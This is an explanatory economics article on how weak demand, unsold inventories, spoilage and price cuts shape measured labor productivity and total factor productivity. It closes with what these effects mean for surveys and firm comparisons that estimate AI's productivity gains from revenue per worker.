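# How weak demand and unsold output affect measured productivity, and what this means for measuring the effects of AI

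## How productivity is calculated and where demand enters

Productivity is the amount of output that a firm, an industry or a whole economy gets from its inputs. Economists follow it because it limits how fast incomes can rise over the long run, and because they often take its growth as a sign of technical progress. The two most common measures are labor productivity, which divides output by hours of work, and total factor productivity (TFP), which divides output by a combined measure of labor and capital. Output depends on demand as well as on what workers and machines can do. A firm that loses customers will usually produce less, even with the same staff and equipment.

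A fall in demand can lower measured labor productivity while workers' skill and effort stay the same, but only if real output falls by a larger percentage than hours worked. Real output may not fall if a factory keeps producing and stores the goods, which count as output when the factory makes them, or if sellers cut prices and sell the same quantity. Employers may also cut hours as fast as they lose orders, or faster, in which case output per hour holds steady or rises.

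### Labor productivity

Labor productivity is real output (output with price changes removed) divided by hours worked:

labor productivity = Y / H

Suppose ten people in a workshop each work 40 hours a week and together build 800 chairs. Output per hour is 800 / 400, or 2 chairs. Orders then fall to 720 chairs a week. If the owner builds only to order and keeps everyone on full hours, output per hour drops 10 percent to 720 / 400, or 1.8 chairs, even though the workers can still build 2 an hour. If the owner instead shortens the work week to 36 hours, output per hour stays at 2. If she shortens it to 35 and the workers still fill the orders, output per hour rises to about 2.06.

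For small changes, labor productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours worked. In the third quarter of 2026, output of US nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent while hours did not change, so labor productivity also rose by 4.9 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This calculation does not show why output rose. The Bureau's *Technical notes* list technology and capital investment among the influences on output per hour, as well as the level of output, capacity utilization and the effort of the workforce. The OECD warned in its 2001 productivity manual that readers easily mistake labor productivity for technical change or for the productivity of individual workers.

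### Total factor productivity

An hour of work yields more with a better machine, and labor productivity credits the whole gain to the hour. TFP takes out the part that comes from having more capital. The method, which economists call growth accounting, goes back to Jan Tinbergen in 1942 and, independently, Robert Solow in 1957. It starts from a production function, Y = A × F(K, L), where K is capital, L is labor and A stands for everything that raises output without any increase in measured inputs. In growth rates this becomes:

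TFP growth = growth of Y − (labor's share × growth of L) − (capital's share × growth of K)

The weights on labor and capital are their shares of total cost. This weighting assumes that firms minimize costs in competitive markets and that doubling all inputs doubles output. Under these assumptions, labor's share of cost equals the percentage by which output rises when labor alone rises by 1 percent, and the same holds for capital.

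Suppose labor's share is 0.6 and capital's is 0.4. In an ordinary year, output grows by 3 percent, hours by 1 percent and capital by 2 percent. TFP growth is 3 − 0.6 − 0.8, or 1.6 percent. Labor productivity grows by 2 percent, which is 0.4 points more than TFP. The difference comes from capital deepening, the growth in capital per hour worked, which is 1 percent here and is multiplied by capital's share of 0.4. Schreyer and Pilat (2001), in *Measuring Productivity*, split actual figures this way. In the US business sector between 1995 and 1999, labor productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year, of which capital deepening contributed 1.0 point and TFP 1.3 points.

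Suppose demand falls while technology stays the same. Output drops by 5 percent, employers cut hours by 3 percent, and the capital stock doesn't change. Labor productivity falls by 2 percent, but TFP falls by 3.2 percent (−5 + 1.8). TFP falls further because there is now more capital for each remaining hour, which the formula counts as capital deepening even though machines are just standing idle. If employers cut hours by the full 5 percent, labor productivity is unchanged, but TFP still falls by 2 percent.

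That result depends on how statisticians measure capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adds up past investment and deducts an allowance for wear, obsolescence and retirement, as its *Office of Productivity and Technology* explains. An idle lathe therefore counts for as much as one that runs two shifts. Schreyer and Pilat give this as one reason why most productivity measures are procyclical, rising in booms and falling in recessions, because statistics capture swings in output quite accurately but swings in the use of inputs much less so. They add a theoretical reason, which is that the cost-share weights come from a model of long-run equilibrium that suits steady expansion better than a sharp downturn. They therefore advise against reading year-to-year changes in productivity as shifts in technology. Some economists estimate the change in how intensively inputs are used and subtract it,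 as in the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) series.

### What the official US series counts

The best-known US productivity figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and cover the business sector. Their numerator is real value added, which is the value of what businesses produce minus what they buy from other firms to produce it, adjusted for price changes. The value-added data come from the national accounts, the same source as gross domestic product (GDP).

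The denominator is hours at work, whether or not they are productive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) starts with the hours employers pay for, which it gets from a monthly survey of employers. It then removes paid leave and adds the unpaid extra hours of salaried staff and the hours of the self-employed and unpaid family workers. *Productivity Measures*, a chapter of the BLS handbook, expressly includes coffee breaks, travel between job sites and machine downtime. It does not mention waiting for customers, but that time almost certainly counts too, because a shop assistant in an empty shop is at work and on the payroll, and BLS deducts only leave.

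International standards are more explicit about idle time. A Philippine government bulletin, LABSTAT Updates' *Concepts and Definitions Concerning the Measurement of Working Time* (2010), summarizes the definition of working time that an international conference of labor statisticians adopted in 2008. Under that definition, hours actually worked include "down time" from temporary interruptions of a technical, material or economic nature, provided the person remains available for work. The OECD's *Cross-country comparisons of labour productivity levels* excludes time not worked because of economic conditions. The two rules are compatible, since the first covers employees who wait at work for orders and the second covers those sent home unpaid. A lost sale therefore lowers output per hour if the employee waits at work, but may leave it unchanged if she is sent home and her hours are not counted.

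Whether labor is measured in hours or workers matters when demand is weak. If a firm responds to a slump by shortening the work week, output per worker falls even if output per hour does not. The two measures can also diverge for years when part-time work spreads. Schreyer and Pilat found that value added per hour in French market services grew 1.8 percent a year over a period ending in 1998, while value added per person employed grew 1.3 percent a year.

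The business sector made up about 77 percent of GDP in 2024. BLS leaves out general government, nonprofit institutions and private households, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. For TFP it also leaves out government enterprises, because subsidies make up much of their capital income. Owner-occupied housing has no adequate measure of hours worked to compare with its output. For government and nonprofits, output is hard to measure. Most of what they provide has no market price, so the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2019), which compiles the US national accounts, values it at cost by adding up employees' pay, the depreciation of buildings and equipment, and purchases from other suppliers.

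When output is valued in this way, measured productivity barely reacts to demand. If a passport office receives a quarter fewer applications in a year when people travel less but keeps its staff, its costs hardly change, so neither do its recorded output and productivity, even though the clerks spend part of the day waiting. If it cuts staff, recorded output falls along with hours, and the ratio stays about the same. Iorwerth notes that using inputs to stand for output imposes zero productivity growth by assumption. The British statistical office found this unsatisfactory, so in December 2003 it asked the economist Anthony Atkinson to report on measuring government output directly. Counting the passports issued would make the office's measured productivity respond to demand.

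The OECD divides all of GDP, including government output, by hours worked. A slump that lowers output per hour in business tends to look milder in the OECD's figure than in the BLS business series, because the government part of GDP does not reflect the fall.

### Ability, effort, use and sales

In ordinary speech a "productive" worker may be one who is skilled, one who tries hard, one who is busy all day or one who brings in a lot of business. For the present question these have to stay apart. *Ability* is what a worker can produce in an hour with the tools at hand, at a normal pace and without interruption. *Effort* is the pace relative to normal. *Use* is the share of working time that goes into production instead of waiting. *Sales* are what customers take. For a single product the first three multiply:

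output per hour = ability × effort × use

Sales are not in the formula, but they affect its result when a lack of orders leaves workers waiting or leads them to slow down. The earlier example of the workshop with 400 hours a week shows how different situations can produce the same statistic.

| Situation | Ability (chairs per hour) | Effort | Use | Chairs built | Chairs sold | Recorded output per hour |
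|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 2.0 | 100% | 100% | 800 | 800 | 2.0 |
| Orders fall, workers wait | 2.0 | 100% | 90% | 720 | 720 | 1.8 |
| Orders fall, workers slow down | 2.0 | 90% | 100% | 720 | 720 | 1.8 |
| Orders fall, building continues | 2.0 | 100% | 100% | 800 | 720 | 2.0 |
| Less skilled crew, full order book | 1.8 | 100% | 100% | 720 | 720 | 1.8 |

Three of the five rows end at 1.8 chairs an hour, but only one of the three involves any loss of ability. A statistician who sees only 720 chairs and 400 hours cannot tell which of the three applies. In the row where workers wait, weak demand lowers productivity while skill and effort stay the same. The row where they slow down is close to this in practice, because people with little to do tend to spread the work out, and economists usually group effort and use together as utilization.

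Better data help measure workers' ability more than their effort or the time they spend waiting for work. For its TFP series, BLS sorts workers into 192 groups by age, education, sex and whether they are employees or self-employed, and gives more weight to the hours of better-paid groups. If employers in a slump dismiss their least experienced workers first, this adjustment captures much of the resulting change in average skill. It doesn't capture changes in effort or waiting time, so an hour from a 45-year-old graduate gets the same weight whether she is working hard or waiting for orders.

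### Aggregate demand and potential output

When a workshop loses orders to a rival, the rival gets busier, and productivity across the industry may not change. Weak demand affects the national figures most clearly when aggregate demand, the total spending on an economy's output, falls. OpenStax's *Aggregate Demand in Keynesian Analysis* divides this spending into household consumption, investment, government spending and net exports (exports minus imports). Strictly, aggregate demand includes only planned spending, so chairs that a manufacturer meant to sell but couldn't are part of output but not of aggregate demand.

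Potential output is the benchmark for judging whether demand is weak. The US Congressional Budget Office (2026) defines it as the amount the economy could produce with labor and capital employed at their maximum sustainable rates. With enough overtime and postponed maintenance, an economy can exceed its potential for a while, and measured productivity may then look better than it will later. In a demand shortfall, spending is too low to buy what existing workers and capital could produce at normal intensity.

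We can count the workshop's potential output, 800 chairs a week, but a country's has to be estimated, partly from productivity statistics. The OECD's manual recommends the long-term trend in TFP as a guide to an economy's underlying capacity. If analysts mistake a fall in TFP caused by weak demand for a slowdown in that trend, they will set potential output too low and underestimate the demand shortfall that caused the fall.

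## What the statistics do with goods that are made but not sold

National statisticians count unsold goods as output in the quarter when workers make them. The goods go into the manufacturer's inventories, and GDP counts an increase in inventories as investment. Weak sales therefore don't lower measured productivity by themselves. Measured productivity falls if the manufacturer then cuts production but not workers' hours, which may happen a quarter or more after customers stop buying.

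### How inventories enter output

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) records production when it takes place. BEA's *Change in Private Inventories* (2019) gives the example of a car over three periods. A manufacturer starts with $10,000 of steel and other materials in stock. In the first period, it turns them into a car worth $20,000. Its stock of materials falls by $10,000 and its stock of finished goods rises by $20,000, so GDP rises by the difference, $10,000. In the second period, the manufacturer ships the car to a dealer. The manufacturer's stock falls by $20,000 and the dealer's rises by the same amount, so GDP doesn't change. In the third period, a consumer buys the car for $22,000. Consumer spending rises by $22,000 and the dealer's stock falls by $20,000, so GDP rises by only the $2,000 that the dealer added.

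The factory's whole contribution belongs to the first period, and it would stay there even if the car stood on the dealer's lot for a year. For the economy as a whole, the rule is:

output = final sales + change in inventories

Final sales are sales to households, governments, foreign buyers and firms that invest in equipment or buildings, minus imports. The change in inventories is negative when customers buy more than firms produce. The sum is the same whether a firm added to its stock on purpose or because it could not sell the goods.

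The *System of National Accounts* (SNA), the international standard from the United Nations, also requires statisticians to record output when the work is complete, not when someone buys the product. For ships, buildings and other things that take months or years to make, they record output bit by bit as work in progress. A house built without a buyer counts as work in progress during construction, and then as a finished product in the builder's inventories if it remains unsold. Output per hour can therefore look healthy throughout a construction boom, even one that leaves many houses empty.

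### A factory over three quarters

Suppose a factory uses 1,000 hours of labor a quarter to make 100 units, and sells them all. Demand then drops to 80 units a quarter and stays there. The manager hopes the drop will pass, so in quarter 1 she still makes 100 units and stores the 20 she can't sell. In quarter 2 she makes 60 and fills the other 20 orders from stock. In quarter 3 the stock is gone, and she makes 80. She keeps all her staff on full hours throughout.

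| Quarter | Units sold | Change in inventories | Units made | Output per hour, staff kept on 1,000 hours | Output per hour, hours cut in step with production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 80 | +20 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 80 | −20 | 60 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Customers leave in quarter 1, but measured productivity doesn't change until quarter 2, when it falls by 40 percent. Sales are the same in both quarters. In quarter 3 measured productivity rises by a third, although demand hasn't recovered and the workers are no better at their jobs. Someone who saw only the last two quarters might credit the improvement to a new machine or a new manager.

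Over the three quarters, the factory makes 240 units in 3,000 hours, or 0.08 per hour. The average would have been the same if the manager had immediately cut production to 80 units a quarter. Storing goods delays the loss of measured productivity but doesn't change the total if the factory eventually sells what it stored. If the manager never cut back, the stock would grow by 20 units every quarter and measured productivity would stay at 0.10 until she ran out of money or space. BEA therefore treats an unexpected buildup of inventories as a possible sign of coming production cuts.

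The last column of the table shows what happens if the manager matches hours to production, with 600 hours in quarter 2 and 800 in quarter 3. Output per hour then stays constant, though TFP would still fall because idle machines count as capital. How closely real employers match hours to production depends partly on the cost of firing and rehiring.

Inventories affect growth rates more than the size of the stock might suggest. The *level* of output depends on the change in inventories, so *growth* in output depends on how that change varies from one period to the next. In the example, the inventory change goes from 0 to +20 in quarter 1, which offsets the loss of 20 sales. In quarter 2 it goes from +20 to −20, which takes 40 units off production while sales are flat. In quarter 3 it goes from −20 to 0, which adds 20 units back. Firms can raise GDP growth just by running down their stocks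 more slowly. In one BEA illustration, inventories fall by $15 billion in one period and by $5 billion in the next, which adds $10 billion to the change in GDP.

Firms in a recession seem to behave more like the factory in quarter 2, when it clears its stock, than in quarter 1, when it builds it up. *A Search Model of Unemployment and Inventories* (Duras, 2019) lists two relevant regularities in US data. Inventory investment is procyclical, so firms add less to their stocks in recessions, or draw them down. But the ratio of inventories to sales rises in recessions, because sales shrink faster than stocks do. Together, these suggest that firms have too much stock for their sales and cut production to work it off. Producing for storage may hold up measured productivity for a short while, but over a whole recession production tends to fall by more than sales, and output per hour tends to fall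 too if firms keep their staff.

The effect of weak demand on measured productivity depends largely on whether the product can be stored. Duras contrasts his model, in which firms can keep unsold goods, with an earlier one by Bai, Ríos-Rull and Storesletten, in which they perish. If the product perishes, losing customers lowers measured productivity immediately, as it does for a hairdresser with an empty chair.

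### Goods that spoil, disappear or end up as scrap

A bakery that bakes 100 loaves a day, sells 80 and throws away 20 has an output of 80 loaves under the SNA, the United Nations standard for national accounts. The SNA treats regular losses from wastage, theft and accidental damage like withdrawals from stock, except that no sale offsets them, so they reduce output. *Change in stocks*, from the French statistical office INSEE, follows the same principle and measures the change in inventories net of deterioration, accidental damage and pilfering. If the bakery's sales fall from 95 loaves a day to 80 and it throws away the rest, its measured productivity falls by about 16 percent, even though the bakers work exactly as before.

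Statisticians following the United Nations standard don't subtract large, irregular losses of stored goods from output. If fire destroys a warehouse or insects get into a grain store, they record the loss in a separate account for changes in assets. They subtract all other losses, including very large ones that happen regularly.

This distinction can change the factory's figures. Suppose the 20 units stored in quarter 1 deteriorate in quarter 2 through ordinary wastage, and the factory makes and sells 80 units that quarter. Recorded output for quarter 2 is 80 minus 20, or 60 units, and output per hour is 0.06. If a freak flood ruins the 20 stored units instead, recorded output is 80 units and output per hour is 0.08, even though the factory makes and sells the same number of units in both cases.

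Unsold goods, such as last year's phones, often lose value without any physical damage. The owner then writes them down, which means lowering their value in the company's books. BEA starts from those books for most industries, so a write-down could look like goods leaving stock and make production seem lower than it was. BEA removes the effects of write-downs, damage and theft when it can identify them. Phones that nobody will ever buy then still count as output in the quarter when the factory assembled them, and the company's loss doesn't affect its workers' measured productivity. If BEA misses the write-down, some of the loss may reduce measured productivity in the quarter when the accountants recognized it, rather than the quarter when demand fell.

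### Price changes while goods are in storage

The value of a stored good can also rise or fall with market prices. Suppose the factory's 20 spare units were worth $50 each when it made them, or $1,000 in all, and it later sells them for $55 each, or $1,100. An accountant who values the units at their original cost would book a profit of $100. National statisticians call this a holding gain and exclude it from output because it doesn't come from production. They value the units at $55 each when they leave the stock, so the $1,100 withdrawal cancels out the $1,100 in sales.

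The same method also excludes losses on stored goods from output. If the price drops to $45, the factory takes in only $900 and is $100 poorer, but the sale and the withdrawal again cancel. So a slump that cuts the value of goods already in the warehouse doesn't by itself reduce recorded output. Price cuts on goods the factory is making now, however, affect the conversion of money values into real output.

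Companies use different accounting methods, with some assuming that the oldest goods leave the stock first and others that the newest do. BEA converts them to a common basis with an inventory valuation adjustment, which is the difference between the change in inventories in the companies' books and the change that belongs in GDP. The series *Change in private inventories* shows an adjustment for nonfarm businesses of −$311 billion in 2021 and −$203 billion in 2022, when prices were rising fast. Without it, rising prices would have counted as hundreds of billions of dollars of extra production. In 2023 the adjustment was +$64 billion, which means that BEA removed losses that year.

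The United Nations standard treats storage as an extension of production for some goods, such as wine that improves with age or a crop whose price rises predictably between the harvest and the following spring. The expected gain in value from storing these goods counts as output. Most manufactured goods don't qualify, so our factory can't raise its output by holding unsold units in the hope of a better price.

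### Factories count production, shops count sales

US productivity figures for individual industries don't all treat unsold goods the same way. For industries that make goods, the Bureau of Labor Statistics starts from shipments, adds the change in inventories, and subtracts resales and shipments between firms in the same industry. The total therefore includes unsold output. For quarterly manufacturing figures, the Bureau extends its annual data with the Federal Reserve's monthly index of industrial production, which also measures what factories make.

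For retailers and wholesalers, by contrast, BLS measures output as gross sales adjusted for price changes, according to the US National Academies. Suppose a clothing shop sells 100 coats in a month and its staff work 400 hours, so it sells 0.25 coats per hour. The next month it orders another 100 coats and its staff work the same hours, but it sells only 80. Its output per hour drops to 0.20 at once, because the 20 unsold coats don't count as output. The company that made the coats has still sold all 100, so its productivity is unchanged. It will feel the loss of demand when the shop cuts its next order, perhaps a month or a season later.

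The national figures don't entirely avoid this, even though GDP follows production, because of how they measure a shop's output. The United Nations standard treats retailing as the service of keeping a selection of goods in a convenient place for customers to buy. A retailer's output is the trade margin, which is the price a good sells for minus the cost of replacing it. A shop earns no margin on an unsold coat, just as BEA's car dealer added nothing to GDP until the third period. The margin is negative if the shop sells the coat for less than a replacement would cost, or if someone steals it.

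The National Academies list the gross margin, sales revenue minus the cost of the goods sold, as an alternative to gross sales for measuring retail productivity. Using it would bring the industry figures closer to the SNA, but they would still depend on how much customers buy. A fall in consumer spending can therefore lower national output per hour through retailing in the same quarter, while manufacturers' measured output is still holding up because unsold goods added to inventories count as output.

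### The import rush of early 2025

In May 2025 BLS reported that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses had fallen in the first quarter at an annual rate of 0.8 percent, the first decline since the second quarter of 2022. GDP had also shrunk, at a rate of 0.3 percent, as Kitco reported in *US worker productivity declines in first quarter* (2025). Little suggests that customers had stopped buying. Companies were rushing to import goods before new tariffs took effect, and Fleming, in *Q1 2025*, describes the resulting drag from net exports as the largest on record.

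A rush of imports shouldn't lower GDP. Statisticians subtract imports only because consumer spending, investment and inventories already include foreign goods. If a wholesaler imports $100 million of Italian tiles and puts them in a warehouse, statisticians subtract $100 million for imports and add $100 million for inventories. But the two figures come from different sources. If the tiles appear in the trade data in March and in the inventory data only in April, first-quarter GDP is $100 million too low and second-quarter GDP is $100 million too high.

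A small error of this kind can have a large effect on measured quarterly productivity growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics takes business output from GDP, so the error changes measured output but not hours. It also publishes quarterly changes as annual rates, as if each continued for a full year. Suppose true output and hours are both flat, but imported goods worth a quarter of one percent of output are left out of the inventory data in one quarter and recorded in the next. Measured productivity would fall at an annual rate of 1 percent and then rise at a rate of 2 percent.

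The published figures swung in this way. In June 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised the first-quarter decline in productivity to 1.5 percent. It later raised its estimate of the second-quarter gain from 3.3 to 4.1 percent, as Batten notes in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*. The Productivity Institute reports that output changed by 5.2 percent and hours by 1.0 percent in the second quarter. Its text calls the output change a decline, but only a rise is consistent with a gain in productivity. Output had fallen by 0.2 percent in the first quarter, according to the June figures, so most of the rebound in productivity came from output rather than hours.

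Manufacturing data make mistimed imports a more plausible explanation. Manufacturing productivity rose at a rate of 4.4 percent in the same first quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), and the sector's quarterly output comes from the index of industrial production, which doesn't involve subtracting imports. The comparison is only suggestive, because BLS measures output differently in the two series and manufacturing is a small part of the business sector. Some of the fall in GDP may also have been real, for instance if customers bought foreign goods early instead of American ones.

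The revisions don't settle how much was mistiming. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has long warned that output for recent quarters changes as more complete data on inventories come in. In June 2025 it raised first-quarter output growth by only 0.1 percentage point, though one might have expected a large upward revision if missing inventories were the only problem. It also lowered its estimate of productivity growth, because it raised the growth of hours from 0.6 to 1.3 percent. In March 2026 BLS lowered its estimates of hours for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, which raised measured productivity without any change in output.

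Combining the first two quarters removes most of the timing problem, since goods missing from the first quarter's inventories should appear in the second's. The same Bureau of Labor Statistics release shows that productivity grew 2.8 percent over the four quarters of 2025, with annual rates of 5.2 percent in the third quarter and 2.8 percent in the fourth. These figures imply that productivity grew at an annual rate of about 1.6 percent in the first half of the year, despite the headlines about a first-quarter decline.

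## When weak demand lowers prices instead of quantities

A manufacturer with fewer orders can avoid unsold stock by cutting its price. Suppose a factory with ten workers sells 100 units a week at $10 each. Demand weakens, but the factory can still sell all 100 if it charges $9. Weekly revenue falls from $1,000 to $900, so revenue per worker falls by 10 percent, from $100 to $90, even though each worker still makes ten units.

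Real output doesn't change either if the deflator (the price index that turns money values into real output) reflects the whole price cut. Dividing $900 by an index that has gone from 1.00 to 0.90 gives $1,000 again. If the index falls only to 0.95, reflecting half the cut, measured real output is $947 and measured productivity drops by about 5 percent. If the index doesn't fall at all, measured productivity drops by the full 10 percent. The error reverses when demand recovers and the factory goes back to $10, because the statistician then counts the price rise as extra output. An index that leaves out discounts therefore makes productivity look more procyclical than it is.

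### How well price indexes capture discounts

Statisticians deflate much of US business output with producer price indexes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Indexes* defines a price as the net revenue a producer receives for a specified product, sold to a specified kind of buyer on specified terms. Discounts, rebates and cheap financing therefore all lower the recorded price. The index also includes price cuts made to clear excess inventory, as in the Bureau's example of an exporter responding to a new foreign tariff. In principle, then, the factory's price cut from $10 to $9 does not change real output.

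The indexes may miss some discounts. Firms report voluntarily, and a few give list prices, which tend to stay the same even when salespeople negotiate discounts. Most prices also refer to a single day, the Tuesday of the week that includes the 13th of the month. The indexes would miss a clearance sale in the last week of the month and would treat a one-day sale on that Tuesday as if it had lasted all month. The choice of day can cause errors in either direction, but in a slump list prices would mostly hide price cuts. The indexes also leave out part of the service sector. In January 2023 they covered nearly 70 percent of its output by revenue.

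Discounts that the price index misses matter more in retailing, where the relevant price is the shop's margin. If a shop buys a coat for $60 and sells it for $100, its margin is $40. Cutting the price to $90 lowers the margin to $30, so a 10 percent discount reduces the price of the shop's service by 25 percent. If the index misses the discount, the shop's real margin output appears to fall by 25 percent even though it sells just as many coats.

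### Revenue productivity and physical productivity

Official statisticians try to remove price changes, but researchers who study individual firms often can't, because most of their data sets contain sales but not prices. They usually divide each firm's sales by a price index for its industry, which removes the industry's average price change but not any difference between the firm's price and the average. The resulting measure is revenue productivity, or sales revenue per unit of input. For a single product, it equals physical productivity (units per unit of input) multiplied by price.

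Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, showed how much this matters by studying producers whose quantities and prices they could observe separately. They used US manufacturing censuses from 1977 to 1997 and chose eleven products that differ little between plants, such as ready-mixed concrete and white bread, so that they could compare quantities across plants. They also estimated the strength of demand for each plant, meaning how much it could sell at a given price.

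Plants with higher physical productivity tended to charge lower prices, while plants with higher revenue productivity tended to charge higher ones. Suppose one concrete plant makes 120 units and sells them at $9, and another uses the same inputs to make 100 units and sells them at $10. The first is 20 percent more productive in physical terms but only 8 percent more productive in revenue terms, because it passes part of its cost advantage on to customers. A plant with loyal customers can look productive because it charges more. Earlier research had used revenue productivity to explain which plants survive. Foster and colleagues found that this measure, which mixes efficiency with price, understated the effects of both efficiency and demand on survival. It also understated how efficient new plants were, since they charged less than established ones.

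The same problem can hide efficiency gains within a plant. Economists had found little evidence that plants become more efficient when they start exporting. *Exporting and plant-level efficiency gains* (2019) attributes this to revenue-based measures, which understate the gains because producers lower their prices as they become more efficient. A firm whose AI tools cut its costs could likewise lower its prices and show little gain in revenue per worker.

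Pozzi and Schivardi (2016), in *Demand or productivity*, used Italian records that include firms' own prices and found that changes in demand were as important as changes in TFP for firms' growth.

### Using inventories to detect unexpected demand

When data on prices are missing, inventories can provide some of the same information. Kumar and Zhang (2018), in *Productivity or Unexpected Demand Shocks*, assume that a firm chooses its workforce, materials, output and price before it knows exactly how much customers will buy. They also assume that the firm aims to end the year with an inventory equal to a fixed share of expected sales. If the inventory ends up above that target, demand was weaker than the firm expected.

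Take a firm that starts the year with 10 units in stock, makes 100 and aims for a closing stock of 10 percent of sales. With 110 units available, it must expect to sell 100 and keep 10. If it sells only 90, it ends the year with 20, and the researchers infer that demand was about 10 percent below expectations. In their notation:

log(sales / (output + opening stock)) = −log(1 + target share) + demand shock

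They estimate the target share from the firm's size, ownership and location, and treat the remainder as the demand shock. They then account for this shock when estimating productivity, so that a year of poor sales is not mistaken for a fall in efficiency.

Kumar and Zhang applied the method to Colombian clothing, plastics and knitting plants from 1977 to 1991. Depending on the industry, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 20 to 30 percent for demand shocks and 26 to 54 percent for productivity. Unexpected demand predicted plant closures better than productivity did. A 1 percent improvement in demand reduced the probability of closing by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, while a 1 percent improvement in productivity reduced it by 0.06 points in clothing and 0.13 in plastics, with no significant effect in knitting. Investment depended more on productivity than on demand.

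The method works only for goods that can be stored, and it gives only a minimum for the demand shock when a firm sells out, which happened in about 7 percent of the clothing observations. It also fails in the case that opened this section, where a manager sees weak demand coming, cuts her price to $9, sells what she planned to sell and ends the year with her target stock. The inventory data show no demand shock, and the lower price reduces measured productivity. The productivity that Kumar and Zhang measure is revenue productivity, which includes any demand the firm foresaw. Some of its apparent effect on investment may therefore come from firms that expected good sales and built capacity for them.

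### What executives say AI has added

Many firm-level studies of AI rely on sales per worker. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 financial executives at US firms, most of them chief financial officers, between November 2025 and January 2026. The median firm had 118 employees and revenue of $46 million. The researchers estimated AI's effect on labor productivity in two ways. They asked executives how much AI had changed output per worker, and they also subtracted the executives' estimate of AI's effect on employment from their estimate of its effect on revenue.

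| AI's average effect on labor productivity | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| As executives reported it | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by their answers on revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The revenue figures are also executives' perceptions, although Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*, described the gap as one between perceived gains and what researchers could measure from indicators such as revenue. The questionnaire, in the *Internet Appendix* by Baslandze and colleagues (2026), gave executives bands to choose from, such as an increase of 1 to 5 percent, and the researchers used the middle of each band. The gap remained when they used the bottom or the top instead. The survey could still have missed small effects on sales, because an executive who saw a gain of half a percent would probably have chosen "little to no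 change", which counted as zero.

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects delay, along with quality improvements that don't yet show up in revenue. Staff already do some tasks faster, but they also spend time experimenting and learning, and the extra revenue comes later. The researchers' main evidence is that the gains executives reported for 2025 closely match the gains implied for 2026 in all four sectors of the survey, which fits a lag of about a year. This evidence is weak because the 2026 figures are forecasts that the same people made on the same questionnaire. Someone who believes AI is already useful will probably expect revenue to follow, even if it doesn't.

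Falling prices would produce the same numbers without any delay. If output per worker rose by 1.8 percent in 2025 and firms had to cut prices by 1.2 percent to sell it, revenue per worker would rise by about 0.6 percent. The survey can't rule this out because the researchers didn't ask how AI had affected selling prices. But their regular surveys of the same panel of firms collect data on price growth, so they could check whether AI users have raised prices by less than similar firms.

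Demand could also limit quantities. Suppose an accounting firm's staff finish each tax return in less time, but no new clients arrive. The firm completes the same number of returns with the same staff, but an executive may well report higher productivity because the work goes faster. Baslandze and colleagues think that executives have a broader idea of productivity than revenue per worker, one that includes better workflows and faster tasks.

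A general slump is a less likely explanation. The researchers asked executives only about changes due to AI, so the answers shouldn't reflect a recession unless executives confused the two, and Bove described US economic growth as still strong in May 2026. Limited demand in particular markets is still possible. Data on actual sales and prices could help show which explanation is right. If delay is responsible, revenue per worker should catch up without unusual price increases. If customers will buy more only at lower prices, units per worker should rise while revenue per worker lags.

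Revenue may also reflect some uses of AI better than others. Among surveyed firms that had invested in AI, implied productivity gains in 2025 were 0.8 percentage points higher for those that considered product development an important reason for investing. The difference was the same for reaching or serving customers. Firms that emphasized production efficiency showed no extra gain in 2025, though they expected one of about 1 point in 2026. The researchers suggest that gains from cutting costs and reorganizing work take longer to arrive. Another possibility is that better products and marketing raise revenue directly, while cheaper production may only lower prices.

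Baslandze and colleagues attribute about 15 percent of the implied gains to capital deepening and the rest to revenue-based TFP. They caution that the TFP portion may reflect changes in markups and in what firms buy from suppliers, as well as efficiency. For example, a company that replaces a bookkeeper with a software subscription raises its revenue per worker even if its sales and total costs stay the same.

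An international survey by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and others, published earlier in 2026, also measured labor productivity using sales, according to People Matters. Nearly 90 percent of firms said that AI had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years, Fortune reported. Some of these firms may have produced more cheaply and passed the savings on to customers, in which case sales per worker would not have shown the gain.

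### When a comparison group removes the effect of demand

Researchers often try to control for demand by comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. In the examples below, AI lets adopters make 4 percent more units per worker, and all firms keep their staff and sell everything they make. The figures are rounded changes in revenue per worker.

| Situation | Adopters | Other firms | Estimated effect of AI |
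|---|---|---|---|
| Prices don't change | +4% | 0% | 4% |
| A slump lowers all prices by 5% | −1% | −5% | 4% |
| The slump lowers adopters' prices by 8% and others' by 5% | −4% | −5% | 1% |
| Adopters cut prices by 3% to sell the extra units | +1% | 0% | 1% |
| Adopters cut prices by 3% and rivals match them | +1% | −3% | 4% |

In the second row, a before-and-after study of adopters alone would make AI appear to have lowered productivity by 1 percent. The comparison group corrects this because the slump hits both groups equally. The correction fails if adopters depend more on customers who cut back, as in the third row. This could easily happen, since AI use and exposure to a slump both differ by industry and firm size. Comparing firms of similar size in the same industry helps, as does checking that the two groups' sales moved together before either used AI.

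In the fourth row, adopting AI causes the price cut, so even a randomized experiment would give an estimate of 1 percent. That would be correct for AI's effect on revenue per worker but too low for its effect on physical productivity. The researcher needs data on prices or quantities to separate the two effects. If rivals match the price cut, as they might in a market for a standard product such as concrete, the comparison happens to give the right answer for physical productivity.

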